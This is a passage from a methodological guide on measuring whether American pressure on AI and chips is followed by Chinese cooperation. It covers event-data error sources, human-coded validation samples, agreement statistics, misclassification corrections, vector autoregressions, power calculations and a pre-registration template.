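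The researcher should also compare each source with its own past, since some speakers are always harsher than others. A simple way is to compute *z* = (*x* - *m*) ÷ *s*, where *x* is the new score, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of that source's earlier scores. Suppose the foreign ministry's spokespeople average 1.8 for blame with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the commerce ministry's average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A blame score of 2 is then ordinary for the foreign ministry (*z* = +0.5) but unusual for the commerce ministry (*z* = +2.0).

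This comparison needs perhaps 20 or more earlier statements. It also works badly for a source who has recently changed roles. For example, Kratsios's statements from before the AI dialogue existed are a poor baseline for what he says about it now.

### When the instructions change

These corrections do not remove one bias. Comparing a source with its own past assumes that the relation between what a government intends and what it lets its media publish stays roughly the same. If Beijing tells every outlet to soften its language before a summit, all the Chinese sources will move away from their past averages at once and in the same direction. Agreement between separate series normally makes a change more believable, but here the series would agree because the outlets had received the same instruction.

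Such an instruction may itself be a friendly signal, since Beijing would be giving up some criticism to protect the summit. It could also be a way to keep the public calm while policy hardens. The text alone isn't enough to tell, but evidence from outside the media can help, such as export licenses, customs records and whether meetings take place on time.

If censors remove an embarrassing article, a researcher who collects the archive a year later will find a milder record than readers saw at the time. Saving each page on the day it appears prevents this, but only for future texts. The White House also edits and removes pages, so its texts need saving too.

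Trump's order to write "super intelligence" in American documents was public, so a researcher can date that change. Instructions to Chinese media are usually secret, so when all of China's outlets change their tone in the same week, outsiders often can't tell whether Beijing has changed its policy toward the United States or only how it describes that policy.

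## Measuring noise and checking scores against human coding

Even if a researcher separates the data by speaker, audience and language, the series will contain mistakes, such as counting one summit five times or attributing an American threat to China. Some mistakes cancel out over a long period, but others push the score in one direction or vary with news coverage, and these can look like a change in policy. The researcher can estimate how common each mistake is by comparing a sample of the records with careful human coding, and can then correct for many of them.

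### What each error does to a series

| Error | Example | Effect on the series |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reports | Forty newspapers print one wire story about a summit | Peaks around the most widely covered events |
| Old events reported as new | An article on the November 2026 chip rule recalls the controls of October 2022 | Echoes of past sanctions |
| Wrong actor or direction | A Chinese threat goes in as an American one | The two countries' scores move together |
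| Plans coded as acts | A preview says that officials "will sign" a deal | Events that come too early or never happened |
| Figures of speech | "Chip war" becomes military conflict | Isolated extreme values |
| Changing sources | The dataset adds 500 news sites | A sudden step or a slow trend in the counts |

Confusing the source of an action with its target is especially harmful in a study of how two governments respond to each other. Suppose China makes ten threats against the United States in a week and the United States makes none, but the program reverses the source and target in one of every five. The data will show eight Chinese threats and two American ones, and a researcher may conclude that the governments were threatening each other.

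Figures of speech produce rarer but larger errors. In June 2019, ICEWS recorded 25 cases of fighting with artillery and tanks between the US government and Iran in Washington, because articles had described a "war of words". Each case scores -10 on the Goldstein scale, the same as five criticisms combined.

A change in sources is harder to notice because no single record is wrong. Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, reports that the daily number of events in ICEWS varies by at least a factor of two, almost certainly because its sources changed. According to the ICEWS documentation, accidental duplicates also increased from about April 2014. The problem is larger in GDELT. An early comparison, Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, found that GDELT's event count grew exponentially along with its supply of articles, while the ICEWS count stayed fairly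 level.

### One agreement, five reports

The invented week from the section on scoring had one agreement (+8), one sanction (-8) and twelve criticisms (-2 each). If the dataset counts the agreement five times, a hostile week becomes a friendly one:

| Score | Agreement counted once | Agreement counted five times |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | -24 | +8 |
| Mean | -1.71 | +0.44 |
| Net verbal cooperation | -11 | -7 |
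| Net material cooperation | -1 | -1 |

Repetition does more harm when some events are repeated more than others. With five copies of every event, the sum would be -120 but the mean would still be -1.71. But Schrodt notes that meetings, press conferences and sensational stories get plenty of coverage, while long negotiations get only occasional coverage. A US–China series will therefore tend to have too many summits and too few working-level talks.

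Repeated coverage of a single event has misled experienced data journalists. In 2014 the website FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart kidnappings in Nigeria after the mass abduction of schoolgirls in Chibok, and reported a steep rise. The site had to apologize because worldwide coverage of that one crime had produced hundreds of extra kidnapping "events" in the data.

### Merging reports of the same event

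The usual remedy is the one-a-day filter, which keeps one event per day for each combination of source, target and code. Schrodt, whose project developed it for repeated stories in a single news feed, explains why it works badly with hundreds of sources. Suppose a program codes each article correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise assigns a wrong code:

| Articles about one act | Chance of at least one correct code | Expected number of wrong codes |
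|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.6 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 2 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 10 |

The filter reduces the correct codes to one but keeps every wrong code that differs from the others. If eight of ten articles about an event are coded correctly, the filter could leave one right event and two wrong ones. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because reprints of a wire story tend to produce the same mistake, which the filter also merges.

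The filter also deletes real events. If Beijing made its nine criticisms in the invented week over five days, and Washington made its three on separate days, the filter keeps at most eight of the twelve. If the five reports of the agreement appeared on three different days and the program used publication dates, the filter keeps three records of that one agreement. The week then scores 0 instead of -24.

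Schrodt rejects a stricter filter that would allow only one event of any kind per pair of countries per day, because governments often meet and criticize each other on the same day. Another possible filter, accepting only codes that appear in several sources, favors reprinted wire stories and discards facts that a single local reporter found.

Grouping the articles before coding them is better. A program finds texts that seem to describe the same event, codes each one and keeps the most common code. With five independent articles and 80 percent accuracy, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. But the program can wrongly merge the American chip rule with China's response, since articles on the two share most of their words, or split one event in two when a later article adds details. A person should read a sample of merged pairs and a sample of similar pairs that the program kept apart.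 A series built from official texts avoids most of these errors, because the researcher can trace each act to one original document.

### The protest test

In the classic test of GDELT and ICEWS, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared both datasets with a list of Latin American protests that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation had coded by hand from local and international news. The average correlation with the hand-coded counts was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. A correlation of 0.222 means that one series accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation between the two automated datasets was only slightly higher, at 0.317.

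They also followed GDELT's links to read the articles. Of 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, 344,481 had a valid link, so they could not check a fifth of the records. Only 21 percent of the valid links led to a true protest once they removed duplicates, old events, planned events and stories about other subjects. For ICEWS, about 80 percent of the events that passed a keyword filter were protests, and fewer than 20 percent of the recorded events were duplicates.

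Comparing 21 percent for GDELT with 80 percent for ICEWS somewhat overstates the gap, because the ICEWS figure describes records that had already passed a filter. The closest equivalent for GDELT is 49.5 percent, the share of real protests among 113,932 records that survived similar filtering, so ICEWS was still clearly more accurate.

These results apply only in part to US–China diplomacy. Every large news agency covers a new American chip rule, while a protest in a provincial town may have no foreign reporter nearby, so automated systems should miss fewer of the important acts. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since the correlations were higher for countries the Western press often covers, for periods with many protests, and for weekly or monthly counts. But heavier coverage brings more duplicates, and a protest is easier to recognize than the difference between a demand and a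 threat. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in the other 19 CAMEO categories.

Schrodt has more direct evidence from a comparison of ICEWS with a dataset based only on the BBC's monitoring of foreign broadcasts. From 1996 to 2008, weekly counts of US–China events in the two datasets correlated at 0.54, while typical weighted correlations across all the major pairs of countries were about 0.45. This is decent agreement for datasets with such different sources. Across all pairs, however, the agreement came mostly from public statements and appeals, and it was weakest for material conflict, the class that usually includes export controls. Both datasets were also machine-coded, so some of the agreement could come from shared mistakes.

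### What ICEWS missed

The company behind the ICEWS coder audited it, and the *Supplemental Appendix* for *Human Rights in Space* (Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the results. Two people checked 500 events in each of CAMEO's 20 main categories. On average, 75.6 percent were coded correctly. Precision was highest for coercion (88.1 percent) and lowest for demands (58.7 percent), which is a problem here because demands are common in Chinese statements on chips.

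Recall was much worse. In 1,000 stories that two people had also coded, ICEWS found 34 percent of the events, or 24 percent if it also had to identify the actors correctly. At those rates, a dataset would contain about 11 false events for every 34 real ones. Part of the shortfall comes from the human coding, since the two people disagreed about the type of event roughly half the time. ICEWS also has many chances to find an act that many newspapers report, so it probably missed far fewer than two thirds of the major US–China events.

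Translation lowered precision from 74.3 percent for English stories to 63.4 percent for Spanish and 61.7 percent for French. The searches also covered Portuguese stories but not Chinese ones, so statements by Chinese ministries reached ICEWS mainly through news in other languages. The program read only the first six sentences of each story, so it had the same weakness as POLECAT with long statements.

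Checking codes against the articles cannot reveal events that the articles left out. In an example from Stundal and colleagues, a Colombian database listed 13 human rights violations by FARC rebels in the town of Samaná from 2002 to 2009, but ICEWS had none that named both the group and the town. For US–China relations, a researcher can use official documents for a similar outside check, counting how many of the 20 acts in the AI ledger appear in a news dataset with the right source and date. This count will overstate the dataset's overall coverage, because the ledger consists of prominent acts.

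### A test on international crises

Diplomatic crises resemble AI disputes more than protests do. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024) had people code historians' accounts of 471 crises from 1918 to 2017, sentence by sentence. To test the resulting dataset, ICBe, they gathered thousands of documents about two of the crises and listed the details that at least five documents mentioned. They found 51 such details for the Cuban Missile Crisis and 30 for the Crimea–Donbas crisis of 2014. ICBe recovered more of these details than any other dataset except ICEWS, but the numbers are too small to support a firm ranking.

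Precision was the larger problem for the automated data. ICEWS has 263 records of nuclear detonations between 1995 and 2019, when governments carried out only about 20 nuclear tests. Before the Crimea crisis, ICEWS recorded dozens of signed agreements between Ukraine and the European Union while officials were still discussing a trade deal that never materialized. It kept recording President Viktor Yanukovych's rejection of the deal after he lost office, because articles about his fall kept mentioning the rejection.

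Its record of sanctions was more useful. It showed when each wave began and who imposed it, but it didn't distinguish later additions from continuing coverage. Similarly, a news-based series on chips would probably show the October 2022 controls clearly but blur the amendments that followed, which are much of what a study of AI policy needs to measure.

ICBe also shows how hard the task is for people. When a student coder applied a label, another student applied the same one 31 percent of the time on average. Among experts, the figure was 65 percent. Agreement reached 73 percent only after a procedure dropped labels without enough support. Coders agreed more on broad questions than on detailed ones. Douglass and colleagues noticed that coders could describe the same message as a threat to do something or a promise not to do it. Coders could read "China will keep talking if Washington adds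 no controls" either way, so a codebook for AI statements has to specify which label applies.

### Tests of newer systems

Language models have improved on the old programs, but there is still little evidence of how well they work for US–China relations. POLECAT seems to have had no public audit on the scale of the ICEWS one. Fan tested yearly scores from a large language model more thoroughly than most. Six research assistants reconstructed 200 cases, each covering one pair of countries in one year, from the same codebook and without seeing the model's answers. Two assistants worked on each case. Their yearly scores correlated at 0.80 with the model's and 0.76 with each other's, so the model agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with each other.

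Prominent relationships were harder for language models. Scores from different models correlated at 0.88 on randomly chosen cases but at 0.82 on five prominent pairs, including the United States and China. A model has to choose among many more events in these relationships, so heavy news coverage helps a program find events but doesn't necessarily help it decide which ones matter.

Fan's data also show why detection rates can mislead. For 561 new sanctions between 1995 and 2018, GDELT contained a hostile event at around the right time in 98.4 percent of cases, compared with 90.0 percent for ICEWS and 83.6 percent for the language model. But GDELT has so many records that it would often contain a hostile event around that time by chance. Researchers should therefore check whether the data record the sanction itself.

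Ma and colleagues found high agreement among human coders and good machine accuracy on official texts, but some of their detailed results are based on very few examples. Only one of their 356 items was motivated by domestic politics. The model found that item, which gave it 100 percent recall for the category, but recall measured on one item is nearly meaningless.

### Drawing the gold sample

The researcher should first fix the codebook and score the whole collection, then draw a gold sample for people to code. Later changes to the prompt would make the test obsolete, since He and colleagues changed many labels just by reordering the codebook entries. The sample needs enough texts from each government and period. It also needs enough texts that the machine did not flag, because flagged texts alone would give the precision but not the recall.

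*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) offers a good model. For each newspaper and sampled month, it randomly selects four articles that a keyword rule flagged and one near miss, which lacked only the policy terms. The full sample has 480 flagged articles and 120 near misses. Three coders first practiced on 60 separate articles. For 120 of the 600 articles in the main sample, two of them coded each article independently.

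US–China statements could form eight groups, split by government, period (before or after the White House adopted the term "super intelligence") and machine label (hostile or not). Fifty texts from each group would make a sample of 400, which is enough to detect large errors but not small ones. If 40 of 50 texts flagged as hostile are truly hostile, the estimated precision is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If a group has fewer than 50 texts, the sample should include all of them.

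The results need weights because such a sample doesn't have the same mix as the full collection. Suppose the machine flags 100 of 1,000 statements as threats, and people check 80 flagged statements and 80 others. They find 64 threats among the flagged statements and 4 among the others. Without weights, recall would be 64 ÷ 68, or 94 percent. Scaled up to the full collection, these results give an estimated 80 threats among the 100 flagged statements and 45 among the 900 others, so recall is about 80 ÷ 125, or 64 percent.

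### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders who read both English and Chinese should label the original texts without seeing each other's answers or the machine's. Fan's assistants finalized their own records before they saw the model's events, so its answers could not influence those records. Ideally, one coder would have grown up in the United States and the other in China, since two people with the same background may miss the same things.

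Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 - Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often they use each label. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders look for threats in 100 statements. Both see a threat in 6, neither sees one in 86, and they disagree about 8. They agree on 92 percent of the statements, but threats are so rare that random labeling at the same rate would produce disagreement on only 18 percent. Alpha is therefore 1 - 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. By the usual convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. This alpha is too low for either, so the coders need a better definition of a threat.

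For the codebook's scores from 0 to 3, the researcher should use the ordinal version of alpha, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 0 and 3. Each of the four scores needs its own alpha. Ma and colleagues' coders averaged 0.907 across their categories, but agreement can be low in one category even when the average is high. If alpha is low, the coders should discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and try again on new texts, because they will remember the old ones.

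High agreement makes a measure reliable but not necessarily valid. Two careful human-coded datasets of political violence list 6,739 and 28 civilian deaths in Mexico for 2021. Most of the gap comes from differences in their rules about which armed groups count.

After the coders have settled their disagreements, the researcher computes precision and recall separately for each government and period. A single overall figure could hide the fact that a model classifies American statements well but Chinese ones badly.

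### Correcting the hostile share

The gold sample also makes it possible to correct the results. Suppose a model labels 45 percent of statements as hostile. Its *sensitivity*, another name for recall, is 80 percent. Its *specificity* is 90 percent, which means that it correctly leaves 90 percent of the other statements unflagged. The true share is

true share = (observed share + specificity - 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

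which gives (0.45 + 0.90 - 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 50 percent. To check this, take 100 statements of which 50 are hostile. The model catches 40 of those and wrongly flags 5 of the others, for a total of 45. The correction for the number of AI records uses the same arithmetic.

The corrected share depends heavily on how well the researcher knows the error rates. If the sensitivity were 70 percent, the true share would be 58 percent, and if it were 90 percent, the share would be 44 percent. Fifty hostile statements in the gold sample are too few to rule out either value with much confidence. For rare labels, the formula can give impossible results. If the same model flagged 5 percent of statements as threats, the corrected share would be -7 percent, so its specificity must be higher than the researcher thinks.

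### Why unequal errors are worse

When the model's error rates are the same for both countries, the measured difference between them shrinks, but unequal error rates can produce a difference where none exists. In the second row below, the model has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent for Chinese statements, while the American rates stay the same.

| Model errors | True share, US | True share, China | Measured share, US | Measured share, China |
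|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both countries | 40% | 60% | 38% | 52% |
| Different for China | 50% | 50% | 45% | 57.5% |

In the first row, the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20, but it still correctly shows China as the more hostile side. In the second row, the two governments are equally hostile, but China appears more hostile by 12.5 points. Collecting more statements would not correct these errors and would make the wrong gaps look more certain.

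Error rates are quite likely to differ between the two countries. A model may score the stock phrase "firmly opposes" as hostile even in a routine Chinese reply, and fail to detect hostility in an American export rule written in dry legal language. If the error rates stay constant, each country's own trend is still usable, as it is with a model biased toward one country, but its movements will look too small. If one ministry adopts new stock phrases, the error rates for its statements can change and produce a false trend.

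Applying the formula to each country separately corrects the second row, provided the gold sample has enough texts from both. Pooling the two countries' error rates would remove only part of the false gap.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference takes the machine's average for the whole collection and adds the average difference (human minus machine) between labels in a random sample coded by people. Suppose the machine labels 45 percent of 1,000 statements as hostile. People code a random 200 of them and label 100 as hostile (50 percent), while the machine labeled 88 of the same 200 as hostile (44 percent). The machine's share is 6 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 45 + 6 = 51 percent.

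More accurate machine labels reduce the standard error more. If the machine mislabeled 30 of the 200 statements, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. With 10 mistakes, it would be about 2.2. Even with a poor model, the estimate stays unbiased as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each statement, so that the researcher can use the results in a regression. A statement that nobody hand-coded keeps its machine label. A hand-coded statement gets the value

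corrected label = machine label + (human label - machine label) ÷ probability of selection

If one statement in five is in the gold sample, the probability of selection is 0.2. When the machine codes a statement as 0 (not hostile) and the human codes it as 1 (hostile), the corrected label is 0 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The opposite mistake gives 1 - 1 ÷ 0.2 = -4. These values make no sense for a single statement, but each mistake in the sample represents similar ones among the statements that nobody checked, and on average the errors cancel.

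"Design" here means the sampling plan. Every statement must have a known chance, above zero, of being selected. The researcher then does not have to assume that the machine errs equally for both countries. Choosing texts for the gold sample because they look interesting would make the method invalid, however large the sample. Neither method can correct for mistakes that the human coders share or for statements that never entered the collection.

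For the AI series, having people code everything is simpler. Schrodt estimates that human coders sustain about six events an hour. At that speed, two people could each code a year's 300 statements in 50 hours. Even at half that speed, they would need only two and a half weeks of full-time work. The statistical corrections are more useful for the companion series on US–China relations as a whole, where GDELT alone adds thousands of records a month. POLECAT is harder to correct because most researchers can't read its source texts and would have to find the articles elsewhere.

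## Testing whether pressure is followed by cooperation

The finished series scores each government's behavior toward the other in each period. A researcher can check whether China's scores rise or fall after American pressure by running a regression on the whole series, or by comparing its scores in the weeks before and after a particular threat or restriction.

### Two equations

The usual regression is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each government's behavior from its own recent behavior and the other government's. With monthly scores and a lag of one month, the equations are:

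Aₜ = a₀ + a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Cₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Cₜ = c₀ + c₁Cₜ₋₁ + c₂Aₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Aₜ is the score of American acts toward China in month *t*, and Cₜ is the score of Chinese acts toward the United States in the same month. Higher scores indicate more cooperative acts.

- a₀ and c₀ are constants that help set each government's usual level.
- a₁ and c₁ measure routine, or how far a government carries on as it did the month before.
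- a₂ measures how Washington responds to what Beijing did the month before, and c₂ how Beijing responds to Washington.
- uₜ and vₜ stand for everything else that moved the scores that month.

If c₂ is positive, Beijing answers in kind, so American pressure is followed by Chinese hostility. If c₂ is negative, pressure is followed by cooperation. Suppose that a₁ is 0.4, a₂ is 0.2, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.3, and that a new chip rule pushes the American score 4 points below normal for one month. China's score is then 1.2 points below normal the next month (0.3 × -4), 1.08 below the month after, and 0.80 below in the third month. The effect fades slowly because each government also reacts to the other's reactions. Economists call the path of China's score after the chip rule an impulse response.

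If a negative c₂ means that a hostile American month makes China friendlier, it also means that a friendly American month makes China more hostile. People who think pressure works don't usually think that kindness backfires, so it is better to enter hostile and friendly American acts as separate variables.

Linear equations also assume that a small provocation gets a small response. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Lebovic 2003) used Cold War event data to estimate thresholds of conflict below which the United States and the Soviet Union were unlikely to retaliate. If Beijing has such a threshold for chip restrictions, it may ignore several minor blacklistings and then respond strongly to one broad rule, and the average coefficient would describe neither reaction well.

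Researchers often report a Granger test, which checks whether adding past American acts improves a prediction of Chinese acts based on China's own past acts. They usually describe a positive result by saying that one series "Granger-causes" the other, but it means only that the first series helps predict the second.

### Before and after a dated restriction

A VAR requires a score for every month, but many months have no prominent act on AI. A researcher can instead use a before-and-after comparison, which requires only a dated restriction and some acts on either side of it. The researcher averages China's scores over a fixed window before the restriction and another after it, then takes the difference between the two averages.

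The chip rule of 16 November 2026 shows how much depends on the window. In the ledger of AI acts, those with China as a source, including joint acts, average +4.5 in the 60 days before the rule and +1.0 in the two weeks after it. Pressure seems to have made things worse. But most of that drop comes from the ministries' vow of countermeasures on 17 November. If the second window starts two days after the rule, the average is +3.7 and China's behavior has barely changed. (Each of the averages rests on two or three acts.)

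Researchers have good reason to skip the first few days after a new restriction, because ministries tend to condemn it immediately, whatever their government plans to do later. But researchers have to make that choice before seeing the scores.

Scores also rise and fall for no particular reason, so the comparison needs placebo dates, when no restriction happened. If China's score rises as much after a third of the placebo dates as it does after a real restriction, the rise after the restriction is unremarkable. Without this check, a researcher can easily find a convincing story in any sequence of events. Schrodt reports that attempts to find "trigger sequences" (chains of events that reliably set off a crisis) in event data have mostly failed despite a wide variety of methods, and suspects that such sequences only appeared to exist in hindsight.

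### What the tests found for great powers

The best-known work on this question is Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990). It applied vector autoregression (VAR) to three event datasets on the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that the three countries reciprocated one another's behavior between 1948 and 1989. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

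The book gives better evidence about offers than about pressure. Its case studies are six cooperative initiatives, from Zhou Enlai's at the Bandung conference in April 1955 to Mikhail Gorbachev's Vladivostok speech in July 1986, including Richard Nixon's trip to China. The general finding is still relevant to threats, because a government that answers in kind will tend to answer a threat with a threat.

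Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, described the behavior of all three powers as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity, so both the routine and the response coefficients in the equations above matter. They also found complex links among the three relationships, so in a test with only two countries, a Chinese response to the Soviet Union can look like a response to the United States.

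The sign of the response between the United States and China has changed over time. *Rationality in International Relations*, a game-theoretic study of the two countries from the early 1970s to the late 1980s, infers the game they were playing from their behavior. Before China opened its economy in 1979, the rational American strategy was to respond inversely to Chinese initiatives. In the 1980s, it was rational for each country to respond positively to the other. A single coefficient for the whole period would average these opposite patterns and might be near zero.

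Yuan, Song and colleagues (2020) ran a more recent test in *The cooperative and conflictual interactions between the United States, Russia, and China*, the study that added Russia to the GDELT comparison. They fitted a VAR with a one-month lag to their twelve series, using 117 months up to September 2001 and 183 months from then to the end of 2016. The table shows the p-values of their Granger tests for the United States and China. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the first series did not help to predict the second.

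| Does this month's ... | help to predict next month's ... | 1992 to Sept. 2001 | Oct. 2001 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US conflict | Chinese cooperation | 0.754 | 0.031 |
| US conflict | Chinese conflict | 0.149 | 0.010 |
| Chinese conflict | US cooperation | 0.295 | 0.760 |
| Chinese conflict | US conflict | 0.042 | 0.269 |
| US cooperation | Chinese cooperation | 0.038 | 0.767 |
| Chinese cooperation | US cooperation | 0.649 | 0.572 |

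American hostility after 2001 helped to predict Chinese cooperation a month later (p = 0.031), but this is poor evidence that pressure works, because a p-value doesn't show whether cooperation went up or down. American hostility also helped to predict Chinese hostility, and even American cooperation (p = 0.027), as we would expect if monthly totals of every kind rise when the press writes more about the two countries. And with 132 such tests in each period, about seven should fall below 0.05 by chance.

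Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, argue that Granger tests can miss influence when two countries' behavior is closely intertwined, because the tests assume that each country's influence can be separated. They used convergent cross mapping, which tries to reconstruct one country's series from the other's. They inferred influence if the reconstruction correlated with the real series at 0.25 or more. In daily ICEWS scores from 1995 to 2015, they found 47 pairs of countries that influenced each other in both directions. These pairs were more likely than others to answer conflict with conflict, but they tended to return to cooperation within days.

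That result suggests why pressure can look successful. If two governments usually retaliate and then reconcile, a window that starts a week after a threat will include the reconciliation. The method can't be applied to the AI ledger, because Frank and colleagues excluded any series with a gap of more than 100 days, and the ledger has no entries between 8 December 2025 and 15 May 2026.

Reciprocity doesn't guarantee that relations improve, either. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, ran VARs on 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in most of them, but this reciprocity did not predict long-term changes in cooperation. A positive c₂ for AI would therefore show that Beijing responds in kind, but not whether the two governments will reach an agreement.

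### Days, weeks or months

The length of the period over which events are aggregated can change the test's result. Shellman, in *Time Series Intervals and Statistical Inference*, examined how it affects VAR coefficients, significance levels, Granger tests and impulse responses, and advised political scientists to be wary of its effects. Freeman (1989), in *Systematic sampling, temporal aggregation, and the study of political relationships*, traced part of the long dispute about American and Soviet rivalry to researchers' use of very coarse time units.

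*The Failed Idea Bin* (2020) uses a toy model from criminology to show how merging time periods can hide an effect. In the model, police stops lower crime in the next period, and crime raises the number of stops by just as much. If a researcher merges two periods into one, the effects cancel and stops seem unrelated to crime. If the researcher merges more than two, stops and crime appear to rise together. Similarly, if American pressure brings Chinese concessions within weeks, while Chinese hostility brings American pressure, yearly totals could show pressure and hostility rising together.

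Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, examined this problem using attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, which the United Nations recorded in five-minute intervals. Bouts of violence, separated by at least one day of calm, lasted 0.4 days on average. But when they added up the attacks by day and ran a standard VAR with 14 lags, Israel appeared to respond to a single Gazan attack for nearly 30 days. They then simulated a conflict in which each side reacted only to the other's last action. Daily data from the simulation still showed Israeli responses lasting more than 10 days, mostly because some actions stretched over several days.

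In one invented example, the estimated coefficients were too large, and in another they were too small. In a third, the true response was -0.1 but the estimates were positive. A similar error in a study of American pressure on China would make a policy that worked look as if it had backfired.

Yuan and colleagues used monthly data because daily and weekly data are noisy, which is reasonable for studying a broad relationship. On chips, however, China's ministries responded to the November rule within a day or two, so the rule and the response would fall in the same month. A VAR with a one-month lag would leave that exchange in the error terms uₜ and vₜ, where we could see that both scores moved but not which country moved first.

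Klinenberg and colleagues recommend using the action as the unit instead of the day or month. Each row then holds one side's action and the other side's next action, and the waiting time can go in its own column. They also add a "zero damage" action for each side after every 48 hours of calm, so that a decision not to respond counts as a response. For AI, a sensible equivalent would be a row that records no response within 90 days. A chip rule that goes through announcement, filing and entry into force should count as one action, just as a week of shelling should.

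### How many months it would take

Even with the right unit, there are too few official acts on AI for a convincing test. Suppose pressure shifts China's score by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The usual aim is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 percent significance level. The number of independent observations needed on each side is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

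or 64 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. Months are not independent, because a bad month usually follows a bad month. If neighboring months correlate at 0.5, and the correlation fades steadily after that, the requirement grows by a factor of (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 - 0.5) = 3. That makes 192 months before the change in policy and 192 after it, or 32 years in all, while formal talks on AI began only in 2024.

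Switching to weekly data doesn't help. A monthly correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a weekly one of about 0.85, which multiplies the number of observations needed by more than 12. The researcher would need about 800 weeks on each side, which is again more than 15 years.

Even if all 23 months of the ledger had a score and were split about evenly before and after the change, the chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation would be about one in ten. An estimate would have to exceed 1.4 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant estimate would be almost three times the true shift. Only a shift of about two standard deviations could be detected reliably, and a shift that large would be visible without a regression.

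Counting restrictions instead of months gives a similar result. The ledger has four American restrictions in 23 months, about two a year. At that rate, collecting 64 would take about 30 years. Counting every blacklisting would reach 64 sooner, but several listings in one quarter are hardly independent tests.

The companion series on US–China relations as a whole comes closer to the required 384 months. If the POLECAT files are current, joining ICEWS to POLECAT would give 371 months, from January 1996 to November 2026. A researcher can therefore test with reasonable power whether Beijing usually responds to American pressure with cooperation, and then check whether the few AI cases look different.

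### What the coefficients cannot settle

More data would make the estimates more precise but would not show that pressure caused what followed it, because governments choose when to threaten. They may do it when talks are already failing, which makes threats look harmful, or when a deal is so close that one more push seems safe, which makes them look effective.

The bias can be large. If China's scores in consecutive months correlate at 0.5 and Washington tends to act when the score is two standard deviations below normal, the next month's score will on average be only one below. This would look like an improvement of a full standard deviation, twice the effect in the power calculation, even if the threat had no effect. The best remedy is to match each restriction with placebo dates on which China's score had followed a similar path. Matching removes the rebound fairly well, but it can't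 adjust for information that negotiators had and the public record lacks. The most useful cases for addressing that problem are restrictions whose dates were set long in advance by a legal deadline or scheduled review.

Governments also react to pressure they expect. If the press reports a draft chip rule in October, China may make its offer or threat before the rule appears in November, which puts the response in the "before" window. Dating the pressure from the first credible report and excluding the week on either side fixes this for public leaks, but not for private warnings. If Beijing gives way to a private warning, the series will show Chinese cooperation with no preceding American pressure, and the test will miss the most successful threats.

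Trade and Taiwan can also move both series at once. The Busan deal came three weeks after China's mineral controls of October 2025, but it was also part of a dispute over tariffs, so looking only at AI would make it seem that Chinese pressure had worked on Washington. Subtracting the change in scores on other topics helps. If China's score on AI rises by 0.8 after a restriction, and its scores on trade and Taiwan rise by 0.6, the restriction can account for only the remaining 0.2.

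This subtraction works well when the topics are linked only by the general state of relations between the two countries. It works badly when the governments bargain across topics, because a Chinese concession on soybeans may be a response to a rule on chips, and the subtraction would count it as evidence against the hypothesis. The researcher should therefore also report the total across topics.

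Unreported acts are the hardest to deal with because they never enter the data. A concession that seems to result from a public threat may really have come from private talks. If one government secretly sabotaged the other's AI project, the victim's retaliation would look unprovoked. Disclosures, court cases and memoirs can reveal some of these acts, sometimes decades later. In the meantime, a researcher can show how fragile a finding is by calculating how many hidden acts, and of what size, would reverse it. If the finding is based on only four restrictions, one secret meeting might be enough to reverse it.

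### A test registered in advance

A researcher who tries several windows and scores will sooner or later find one that supports either side. If pressure had no effect at all, about 25 of the 500 or so defensible aggregations that *Working with Event Data* counts would still be significant at the 5 percent level. The protection is a pre-registration, a public document that fixes the choices before the data exist. A short one for this question could read:

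| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | China makes more substantial offers on AI after a new American AI restriction than it would have made otherwise. |
| Cases | Every American restriction on AI or advanced chips published after the registration date. Those of 2025 and 2026 don't count, because their aftermath is already known. |
| Main series | Average offer score (0 to 3) of Chinese official statements on AI, with senior leaders and spokespeople apart. The spokespeople's series decides the result. |
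| Second series | Chinese cooperative acts with a medium or high cost to Beijing. |
| Date of pressure | The first credible public report of the restriction. |
| Lags | Days 8 to 90 after that date, minus days 8 to 90 before it. Windows of 30 and 180 days are checks only. |
| Placebo dates | 200 random dates from the whole series, at least 90 days from any restriction, matched on China's scores over the previous 90 days. |
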